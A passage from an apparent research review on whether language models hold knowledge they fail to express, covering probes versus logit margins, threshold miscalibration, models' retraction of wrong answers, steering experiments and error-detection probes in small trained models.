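Supplying the first token can also help a model guess the answer. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without knowing it. As a control, Sok and colleagues chose questions where none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the right answer. They compared the right first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. Four models changed their answers about as often after either token, but they were more confident when continuing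 from the right one in 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore had some information about the right answer, though much less than perfect knowledge, and could not easily use it. When Llama-3.1 8B searched through possible first characters without help, it usually remained most confident in its own wrong start.

Larger models show a similar gap between storing a fact and recalling it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts models had encoded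 but could not recall directly. The criteria widen the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests but as known only if it passes all four.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems visible only to a probe. On this view, the fact is hard for the model to recall, but researchers can show that the model has it without access to hidden states.

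### A model that always says yes

Villuri and colleagues asked whether a gap needs internal access at all. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model had to answer YES or NO. The 1,200 trials used 600 valid conclusions and 600 false ones, each of which differed from a valid conclusion by a single change in meaning. One change turned "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" into a claim that the module builds and the application is marked as tested. ("CI" is software that tests code automatically.)

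The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so exactly half its answers were right. It also answered YES to another 503 false conclusions that the researchers had generated using fixed rules. Judged by its replies alone, the model seemed unable to distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated the two classes of trials with an AUROC of 0.964. The trials came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, and the probe was always tested on a structure absent from its training data. The model's logit margin between YES and NO, which can be read from the output scores without a probe or any training, also separated the trials, with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information therefore reached the output scores and was lost when the model converted them into an answer.

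The model answered YES to every conclusion because every margin was above zero, the point where its answer switches from YES to NO. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Valid conclusions still mostly had larger margins than false ones.

In a made-up example, six margins have an average of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.63, so their average is also 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

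| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| valid | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| false | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| valid | 2.8 | YES | YES |
| false | 2.3 | YES | NO |
| false | 2.0 | YES | NO |

Raising the threshold from zero to 2.5 increases the number of right answers from three to five out of six. It doesn't change the order of the margins, so the AUROC stays at 0.89, the fraction of pairs of a valid and a false conclusion that are in the right order (eight of nine).

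Villuri and colleagues did the same with the real margins. They fitted one threshold on 29 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each of the 30. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, with an average threshold of 2.93. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, but it relied on half the conclusions being valid, which a user would rarely know.

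Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUROC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the trials used for this comparison. The examples seem to have helped mainly by shifting the threshold, without teaching the model much about logic. They also changed the ranking a little, as the old and new margins had a rank correlation of 0.79. Letting the model reason before it answered raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, which suggests that reasoning adds some real computation.

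The offset depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options in five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some correlation is inevitable, because each answer comes from comparing a margin with a threshold. Within each model, the quality of the ranking varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, which is more informative.

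### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe can show what has gone wrong. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | Nothing that reads the existing states with a linear probe |

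The small model's logic answers are mostly miscalibrated. A little of its knowledge is also hidden, since the probe ranked conclusions better than the margin did, by 0.076.

Part of the probe's success did not come from checking the logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, because some false conclusions sound implausible on their own. Without premises, it reached 0.933 on negated conclusions, which made up 527 of the 600 false conclusions in the main set. The best evidence for real verification comes from false conclusions that swap who does what, where the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them.

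A maze task removed all clues of this kind. An ant starts at the origin and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone was no help, and a control probe given only the position scored 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is close to the "absent" diagnosis. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

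The maze results show that the probe does not find a strong signal everywhere. They also complicate the claim that little is concealed, because the gap on the short paths, 0.118, is larger than the gap in the logic task, and plausible wording cannot explain the maze gap.

In the logic task, the gap between probe and margin shrank as models grew:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
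| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gap, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free replies were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Its threshold was fine.

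The fall in the probe's advantage from 0.076 to 0.008 exaggerates the change, because the task became too easy. At 0.6B, the margin was 0.113 short of a perfect score, and the probe closed about two-thirds of that gap. At 8B, the margin was only 0.020 short, and the probe closed about 40% of the gap. The remaining advantage still has some practical value. A probe gave the right verdict on 52 of the 4B model's 82 errors, but its overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model had judged correctly.

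One kind of failure falls outside the three diagnoses. When models had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not, the larger models' margins sometimes reversed. In one case the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in the wrong order, which no threshold can correct.

### Errors visible in the text

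Most research on hidden knowledge examines answers that models write freely. Villuri and colleagues therefore also asked models to write the conclusions themselves, and probed the same kinds of token as Orgad and colleagues had. They compared the probes with a classifier given ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

With labels based on matching keywords, the ten visible features predicted correctness about as well as the probes did (0.870 versus 0.856). With labels from two stronger language models, the features did much better than the probes for the 4B model (0.947 versus 0.818). The features worked well because these models often failed visibly, by writing fragments or half a conclusion. The keyword labels also distorted the results because they depended partly on the same features. They marked 15.7% of the answers as right, compared with 5.5%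 for the stronger models' labels.

The hidden states may still contain other information about errors, but this design cannot detect it because the text already reveals so much. The finding also comes from models that wrote poor proofs, and a wrong name such as "Caerleon" gives fewer clues than half a sentence does.

Even for short factual answers, length can predict errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the length of Mistral-7B's answers alone detected false ones with an average AUROC of 0.693 across three sets of questions. EigenScore, which compares the hidden states of several sampled answers, scored 0.694. Scores also depended on how answers were labeled. On one set, a confidence measure scored 0.852 when word overlap decided which answers were right, but only 0.584 when a language model judged them.

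Some benchmarks are built in a way that makes wrong answers recognizable from the text alone. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a score based only on text reached 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular benchmark that pairs right answers with invented ones. On HaluBench, the same score was no better than chance, but two trained probes still reached about 0.91, so surface clues do not explain every successful probe.

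But a successful probe may not reveal anything about the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect unsupported claims from the hidden states of a different model, which only reads the response. They reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.664 for response length, and still reached 0.881 among responses of similar length. The probes therefore detect more than length, but the signal comes from the model that reads the response, and the model that wrote the response may not have represented it.

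### Can a threshold explain failures of recall?

The threshold account cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result. Adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves their order unchanged, so it also leaves K unchanged. Their comparison even includes a logit margin. They calculated P(True) from the model's scores for two letters, A for "correct" and B for "incorrect":

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

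This value rises whenever the margin between A and B rises, so ranking answers by either one gives the same order. The probe still ranked answers better than P(True) in every combination of model and question type. If text artefacts do not explain the difference, the models' knowledge of these facts is partly concealed, in Villuri and colleagues' sense.

P(True) may have been at a small disadvantage. In the Volvo example, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" exactly the same score, and K counts a tie as a failure. Counting the tie as half a success, as AUROC does, would raise K from 5/8 to 5.5/8. Gekhman and colleagues also used P(True) without the worked examples that had considerably improved it in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to outperform every possible external score, but they tested only three.

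The tasks also differ in what the model has to do. In the logic task, it only has to check a conclusion it is given against premises in the prompt, while in the recall task it has to retrieve an obscure fact from its weights. Even if the gap between probe and margin is small in the logic task, it could still be large in the recall task.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to pick the right option from the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probes beat the models' own choices by about 20 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, but by less than one point on most tests of factual knowledge. Park and colleagues explain the large gaps by showing that the hidden states represent the right option and the model's choice along different directions. When they adjusted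 Llama's hidden states to align the two, its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%.

A bias towards certain options could account for some of this. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the right answer to about half the questions is that there isn't enough information to tell. Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time. A probe trained on BBQ can learn how often that option is right. A simple correction to the model's scores could do the same, but Park and colleagues did not include one in their main comparisons. True and false answers in TruthfulQA also differ in wording, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text score reached 0.69 there.

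The threshold account has limits. Villuri and colleagues tested only synthetic problems in English, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and did not change the offset inside the model to confirm that it causes the errors. They conclude that the offset affects small models and disappears with scale. It did in their logic task, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports extreme leanings towards yes or no in current models, including reasoning models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found response biases across ten frontier models, with a different pattern in each. Larger models may therefore still need a threshold check, especially on questions without a provable answer.

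### Baselines for a claim of hidden knowledge

Together, these experiments set a higher standard than beating the model's stated answer. To support a claim that a model knows something it does not express, a probe should outperform each of the following:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Length, format and wording of the answer | The error is visible in the text |
| Wording and difficulty of the question | The probe recognises hard questions |
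| Log-probability of the answer | The probe reads ordinary output confidence |
| Logit margin or P(True), with a fitted threshold | The output scores contain the information, but the decision rule loses it |
| The model with worked examples, or trained on the same labels | The probe's advantage comes from its training data |
| A probe on another model's hidden states | The information concerns the question or the text, and any capable reader could extract it |

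A careful judge should assign the labels, because labeling by word overlap can create a false signal. The last baseline should also include the test that Ashuach and colleagues used, on questions where the two models differ.

Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment covers most of this list. The probe beat the text baselines and narrowly beat the margin, but a probe on the hidden states of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, did better than both, at 0.990. This would be expected if the probes detect whether a conclusion is valid, which does not depend on the model reading it. Gekhman and colleagues control for question difficulty by comparing answers to the same question, and they include log-probability and P(True). They do not report a text-only score, a trained or prompted version of P(True), or a probe on another model's states. Running those three comparisons on their 1,700 questions would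 show how much of the 40% gap remains.

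## Why models rarely take back wrong answers

Models sometimes give a wrong answer that conflicts with facts they state when asked a different question, so no probe is needed to show that they have those facts. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers of this kind and measured how often models take them back. Unlike Gemma in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, these models were not told to check their answers, and had to retract them unprompted, immediately after writing them.

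### Answers the model has the facts to reject

One such answer is Hillary Clinton, whom a model names as a politician born in New York City, although it gives Chicago as her birthplace in a separate conversation. If it gave New York there too, Yang and Jia would exclude the answer, because a failure to retract would then show only that the model has the wrong birthplace. To test for retraction, they repeat the original question with "Hillary Clinton" as the start of the model's reply and let it continue. It may stop there, or add that Clinton was born in Chicago and doesn't fit the question.

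A reply counts as a retraction if it indicates that the answer doesn't fit, even if it offers no replacement. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the replies and agreed with people on 77 of 80 examples. In one example from its instructions, a model is asked to name a football manager born in Sydney and answers Guus Hiddink, then adds that he was born in Melbourne. This counts as a retraction even though the reason given is wrong, since Hiddink was born in the Netherlands.

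One set of questions asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace. The other names a celebrity's parent and asks for a child, as in "Name a child of Joe Jackson". The tests also contain right answers, so that they can reveal a model that retracts too much. Two measures summarise the results:

recall = wrong answers retracted / all wrong answers

precision = wrong answers retracted / all answers retracted

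| Model | Birthplaces: recall | Birthplaces: precision | Parents: recall | Parents: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.88 |

The models took back at most about a quarter of their wrong answers, but when they did retract, they were usually right to. Some of the precision figures come from very few retractions (about 17 for OLMo's 0.88). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, retracted 53% of its wrong answers about birthplaces, with a precision of 0.91.

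Recall also depends heavily on the question's wording. When Yang and Jia asked Llama 3.1 8B "Can you name…", its recall on birthplaces rose to 0.46. When they asked "Which…" and added "Just name one", it fell to 0.06, perhaps because that wording encourages the model to stop after the name. The 26% therefore describes the model's recall under one particular prompt.

### Silent awareness or mistaken belief

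There are two possible reasons for the low recall. Under *silent awareness*, the model registers that Clinton is the wrong answer but doesn't say so. A probe should then rate wrong answers as wrong whether or not the model retracts them. Under *mistaken momentary belief*, the model doesn't register the error while it is answering, so the probe should rate unretracted wrong answers like right ones.

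Yang and Jia trained linear probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on UTQA, a collection of questions unrelated to their retraction tests, then applied the probes to the answers about birthplaces and parents. In the models they examined, the resulting belief score was a better predictor of whether the model would retract an answer than of whether the answer was right. The models tended to retract answers when the score was low and to let wrong answers stand when it was high, which supports the explanation that models fail to retract wrong answers because they believe them.

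Ordinary uncertainty doesn't explain when Llama retracts its answers about birthplaces, because three measures of uncertainty predicted retraction barely better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC was 0.518 for the entropy of the answer's tokens, 0.533 for agreement among five sampled answers, and 0.505 for the spread of those answers.

Probes often transfer poorly between datasets, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes this problem as unsolved. A probe trained on UTQA might therefore miss an error signal specific to birthplaces. Poor transfer can't easily explain why the same probe predicted retraction well without being trained to, but the probe could still be missing a second signal.

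Yang and Jia's own results suggest that such a signal exists. They trained a different probe on Llama's right and wrong answers to the same kind of question, and it judged 81.9% of answers correctly. If we count a retraction as a judgment of "wrong" and no retraction as "right", Llama judged only about 61% of the answers about birthplaces correctly. So the hidden states held more information about errors than the model used. The probe may have relied partly on a shortcut. For example, wrong answers in this set might name very famous people more often. Even so, the result is evidence against a simple version of mistaken belief, in which nothing inside the model distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

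Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined what a transferred probe reads. Lu had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics questions and questions about film roles, then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. Lu kept only confident judgements and sorted the answers into four groups:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
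|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Correctness and the model's judgement usually agree, so most answers fall into A or D, where a probe for one also works as a probe for the other. The informative groups are B and C. If a model writes that 14 × 14 is 197 and then endorses that answer, a probe for correctness should give it a low score and a probe for the model's judgement a high one. Lu computed a direction for each from the groups' average hidden states at the end of the answer, before the model had seen the request for a judgement:

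judgement = ½ [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness = ½ [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

Lu then tested directions computed on mathematics on films, and vice versa. On the conflicting answers, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Even a simple direction from wrong answers to right ones, computed without using the model's judgement, ranked endorsed errors above rejected right answers in every test.

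This supports Yang and Jia's use of the word "belief", since a probe trained on correctness in one dataset and applied to another seems to follow what the model would endorse. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports something similar in conversations with Qwen 2.5 7B, where the output of a probe fitted after the model's first answer followed whichever answer the model later kept. But if the probe follows endorsement, a high belief score for Hillary Clinton can't show that the hidden state lacks information about the error. The best reading of the evidence is that the models had some information about these errors, but retraction depended mostly on a different signal that was closer to endorsement.

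### Steering the belief

Correlation alone can't show that belief controls retraction, so Yang and Jia used steering to change the models' beliefs. Their steering vector, which also came from UTQA, was the average hidden state after right answers minus the average after wrong ones. Subtracting this vector to push the state towards "wrong" raised recall to between 0.70 and 0.93 in all three models and on both sets of questions. Adding it lowered recall to 0.03 or less. One steered model wrote that Sterling K. Brown isn't from Johannesburg and named Sharlto Copley, who is from there.

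The successes look less impressive once right answers are included. Llama's birthplace test had 1,202 answers, and the published rates imply that half were wrong. The counts below are calculated from those rates.

| Llama 3.1 8B, birthplaces | Wrong answers retracted (of 601) | Right answers retracted (of 601) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 155 | 17 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Steered towards "wrong" | 557 | 523 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
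| Steered towards "right" | 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| "is" added, no steering | 345 | 73 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Steering towards "wrong" made the model retract almost everything. In general, if a share w of all answers is wrong, and a model retracts a share R of the wrong answers and F of the right ones, then

precision = wR / (wR + (1 − w)F)

If the model retracts right and wrong answers equally often, R equals F and the precision equals w, the share of answers that are wrong. In a test where half the answers are wrong, a recall near 1 with a precision near 0.5 therefore means that the model retracts nearly every answer, right or wrong. The same steering gave Qwen a precision of 0.85 on the questions about parents because that test had 1,000 wrong answers and far fewer right ones.

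The direction from UTQA is more effective than two others that Yang and Jia computed from the birthplace questions themselves. Steering along the difference between right and wrong answers to those questions gave a recall of 0.79, and steering along the difference between answers that Llama had and hadn't retracted gave 0.73. About 57% of the retractions produced by the second direction turned the answer into an odd phrase like "Hillary Clinton's friend", as did 18% of the retractions used to compute it.

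Steering affects retraction partly by changing whether the model keeps writing. Steering towards "right" made the model more likely to stop right after the name, before it could retract the answer, while steering towards "wrong" made it more likely to go on to the person's birthplace and profession, which can expose the mistake. To separate this from the rest of steering's effect, Yang and Jia added "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue from "Hillary Clinton is".

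Adding the word "is" raised Llama's recall on birthplaces from 0.26 to 0.57 without any steering, though it lowered precision somewhat. The model would therefore have produced many of the missing retractions if it had written a few more words. On the questions about parents, the extra word made almost no difference (0.14 compared with 0.15), perhaps because a sentence about a celebrity often begins with a profession and seldom mentions parents. Steering still worked after "is", moving recall on birthplaces to 0.97 in one direction and 0.32 in the other, so it does more than determine whether the model stops.

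Yang and Jia then traced how the change reaches the words that follow. In attention, the *weights* determine how much a later token takes from an earlier one, and the *value vectors* determine what it takes. Steering towards "wrong" slightly increased the weights on the answer. But when the researchers copied the weights from the steered model into the unsteered one, for the 48 parts of the attention mechanism that had changed most, recall on birthplaces only rose from 0.57 to 0.59. Copying the value vectors at the answer's last token raised it to 0.98, as high as full steering. On the questions about parents, copying the value vectors raised recall from 0.14 to 0.56, compared with 0.82 for full steering. So steering works mainly by changing what later tokens take from the answer, rather than how much they take.

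Steering with the same vector also corrected some mathematical errors. Yang and Jia took 188 school word problems that Llama had got wrong and steered it around the first wrong token of each solution. One problem describes a download that has to restart from the beginning after 40%. Llama had written that only 60% was left to download. When steered towards "wrong", it wrote the same phrase and then added that the whole file had to be downloaded again. Steering in this direction led to the right final answer in 38% of the problems. Steering towards "right" also fixed 18%, so roughly half of the gain may come from disturbing the solution in either direction.

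### Training the model to judge its answer

Besides steering the models, Yang and Jia trained them to retract wrong answers. They added "is the correct answer" after each right answer in the training data and "is not the correct answer" after each wrong one. They trained for two passes through the data, adjusting a small set of added weights.

| Model and questions | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
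|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, birthplaces | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Llama, parents | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, birthplaces | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| OLMo, birthplaces | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Unlike steering, training taught the models to separate right answers from wrong ones, but it also made Llama reject more right answers. On birthplace questions, Llama rejected 142 of the 601 right answers (24%), up from 17 before training. On questions about parents, the share of right answers it rejected rose from about 4% to 10%. Its precision still improved there, but only because it retracted so many more wrong answers.

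Retracting right answers would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most answers are right. If only 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong and the retraction rates for birthplaces stayed the same, the trained model would retract about 85 wrong answers and 213 right ones. The untrained model would retract about 26 wrong answers and 25 right ones. A user might still prefer the trained model, but would have to check the answers it retracts rather than assume they are wrong.

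Training seems to have built on the existing mechanism, since the steering vector from the original model still controlled the trained one. Pushing towards "wrong" made the trained model reject every wrong answer and almost every right one. Recall on birthplaces fell from 0.85 to 0.28 when the model was pushed towards "right". The steered model kept the wording it had learned in training.

Yang and Jia also applied the original probes to the trained models, without retraining the probes, and found that the belief score now matched the truth more closely. They conclude that training made the models' beliefs more accurate and didn't just change their wording. But the probes had always predicted retraction better than correctness. Once training had tied the model's verdicts to correctness, a probe that only predicted those verdicts would also match the truth better. The hidden state at the end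 of the answer might encode the verdict the model is about to write, even if the model still evaluates facts in other settings as it did before.

Testing the trained models on new kinds of question would help to decide between these explanations, but they were tested only on the kind they were trained on. Yang and Jia used either birthplaces or parents for both training and testing. A model could do well on such a test by learning which kinds of name tend to be wrong. It might also learn to tell the names it tends to produce from names in a database, because the models produced too few right answers and the researchers added some from the reference data that the models could verify. The trained models also give a verdict on every answer, which is closer to a compulsory check than to a spontaneous retraction.

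The separate probe that classified 81.9% of answers correctly can also be used to get retractions without training the model. Yang and Jia steered the model towards "wrong" when the probe classified an answer as wrong, and towards "right" otherwise. On birthplaces, this gave Llama a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.81, close to the trained model's results. This shows that the information in the hidden states is good enough to produce useful retractions once something connects it to the direction that controls them. But the probe was trained with labels, so the method doesn't show that the model could judge its answers unaided.

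### The same error in a user's message

A model may also be less critical of text in its own reply than of the same text from a user. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing identical errors in both positions. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and the model's reply already begins "The answer is 3". In the other, the wrong answer is part of the user's message. Everything else stays the same, so a model that corrects the user's error has the knowledge to correct its own. Tsui measures the gap as a *blind spot*:

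blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer after 60% of errors in users' messages but only 21% of those in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average blind spot on tasks from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before they answer. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Models trained to reason had little or none, which Tsui links to the many corrections in their training texts.

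Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Like Yang and Jia's "is", "Wait" keeps the model from ending its reply, but it also suggests that something is wrong. Tsui's main tests contain only wrong answers, so they can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right one.

Tsui or another model wrote most of these errors, and a model may find "The answer is 3" easy to reject because it would never have produced it. When errors that models had really made and left uncorrected were moved into the user's message, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to catch at least that many, though some of the remaining errors probably reflect missing knowledge. The low rate also fits the idea of mistaken belief, because a model that finds its own error convincing may accept it from a user as well.

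The position of an error still has a measurable effect inside the model. Tsui subtracted the average hidden state for errors in the user's message from the average for errors in the model's reply, then steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards the "user" side. In most tests, the models corrected more of the errors in their own replies, while random vectors of the same size mostly had little effect. The word "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states along this direction, so it must work differently. Tsui's account is compatible with Yang and Jia's, since placing an error in the user's message might lower the model's belief in it.

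### Interruptions when the text goes off topic

Large models do sometimes stop themselves mid-reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) observed this while pushing models off topic. They gave five models 38 everyday requests, such as how to calculate a probability or fold a fitted sheet. At every token, they added a vector for an unrelated subject to the hidden states. They set the vector's strength so that another model scored the first attempts at about 30 out of 100 on average.

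In one case, the vector represented body positions. Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. Its first attempt scored 0 and its second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics. The model restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 responses, and both restarted and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

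Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so the restarts can be explained without assuming that the model notices the interference with its hidden states. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the same model the beginnings of off-topic responses as the start of its reply, with the steering switched off. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95% of these restarts led to a better answer. With steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those restarts helped.

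There is some internal evidence, but it is weaker. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between responses that matched their question and responses that didn't. Suppressing these features cut the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while suppressing random features of similar activity did not reduce it. About half of the 26 were no more active in off-topic text, so they don't form a clean detector of errors.

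McKenzie and colleagues also found that the model stayed on topic better after a restart than after an equally long passage of good, on-topic text. With the same steering in both cases, its continuations scored 54.5 after a restart and 30.4 after the passage, compared with 8.7 with neither. Something about restarting helps the model resist the steering, but it could be the wording of the correction itself.

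These errors are much easier to see than a wrong birthplace. A paragraph about lying down clearly doesn't answer a question about probability, whereas Hillary Clinton is a politician, so her name looks like a suitable answer until the model recalls where she was born. Yet even when the off-topic text was visible and no steering was applied, the model announced a mistake in fewer than one case in seven. So failure to detect errors can't be the only reason for silence, although the count leaves out cases where the model returned to the topic without saying so.

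It is easy to make models restart more often. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised its rate of restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about the same share of restarts succeeded. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of normal answers and invented responses that go off topic, admit it and start again, without training it to write the off-topic parts. The more of these responses the mixture contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but its restarts succeeded no more often than before.

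This result is compatible with Yang and Jia's better ones because the tests measure different abilities. Their models had to judge whether a name was right. The model here had to produce a better answer while still being steered, which may limit how good any second attempt can be.

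## Training on text that contains mistakes and corrections

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on invented restarts made it restart more often but no more successfully. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning came after the model had already learned from a huge body of text in which authors seldom take back what they have just written. Testing this idea requires control over all of a model's training data, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Meta and the university MBZUAI gained by training small models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems. They first trained models on solutions without mistakes, then on solutions with mistakes and corrections.

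### Problems with a fixed order of steps

The first experiments are in Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and have 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. Each problem lists, in scrambled order, how various quantities depend on each other, then asks for the value of one of them. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap around after 22 (17 + 13 gives 7). This keeps the calculations easy, so the difficulty lies in working out which quantities the answer needs and in what order to compute them.

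One problem asks how many backpacks there are at Central High, and its solution has six steps:

| Step | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | School daypacks in each dance studio | p = 17 |
| 2 | Messenger backpacks in each film studio | W = 13 |
| 3 | Film studios at Central High | B = p + W = 7 |
| 4 | School daypacks in each film studio | g = 12 + W + B = 9 |
| 5 | All backpacks in each film studio | w = g + W = 22 |
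| 6 | All backpacks at Central High | c = B × w = 16 |

The problem also describes the studios at Riverview High, which the answer doesn't need. The training solutions contain no mistakes or unnecessary steps. After training on problems with up to 15 operations, the model solved 99% of new problems with 15 operations and 78% of problems with 23.

The model's most common mistake was to start defining a quantity too early. After step 1, for example, it might write "Define Film Studio's School Daypack as", although that quantity depends on W and B, which have no values yet. The model can't erase those words, and its training text contained no examples of retracting a mistake.

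### A probe for whether a step is ready

To look for an error signal, Ye and colleagues cut a solution off after a complete sentence and added the name of a quantity. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state, just after the name, to predict whether that quantity could be computed next. Because a bare name is unlike anything in the training text, they also trained a small adjustment to the model's input layer and left the rest of the model unchanged.

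The probe was right about 99% of the time over all quantities, but only 57% to 77% of the time on the quantities where the model made its first mistake, depending on the type of problem. Ordinary cases greatly outnumber mistakes, so the overall figure mostly reflects ordinary cases. The probe seldom rejects a quantity that is ready, though, so its warnings are still informative.

Part 2.1 emphasises the mistakes that the probe missed. The hidden state marked those quantities as ready when they weren't, so the mistakes seem to come from the model's internal plan rather than an unlucky choice of words. Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) emphasises the majority of mistakes, which the probe caught, and calls the model's state "regretful". The paper suggests that the model processes many candidates before it writes a name, then attends to one quantity and can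 better detect that its inputs are missing. The probe can't confirm that the model's assessment changes in this way, because it needs the name as input and so can't show how the model assessed the quantity before writing the name.

Another probe read the hidden state before the first step of the solution and predicted which quantities the answer would need. The model almost never computed unnecessary quantities on ordinary problems, so Ye and colleagues replaced the final question with one about a different quantity. On one set of these problems, the model computed 449 unnecessary quantities in solutions that were otherwise correct. The probe had already classified 288 of them as necessary, although it classified 96% of all quantities correctly.

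Some mistakes are therefore visible before the model writes anything, but only to someone who knows the right plan. The probe's output matches the model's mistaken plan and doesn't indicate that the plan is wrong.

### Using the probe to trigger a retry

In Part 2.2, Ye and colleagues used the readiness probe while the model was writing. After each sentence, the probe checked whether the step had been ready. If it had not been, the program deleted the sentence and the model drew a new one at random, with at most ten retries per solution. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose from 78% to 80%. Beam search, which keeps several likely continuations and chooses among them, helped even less.

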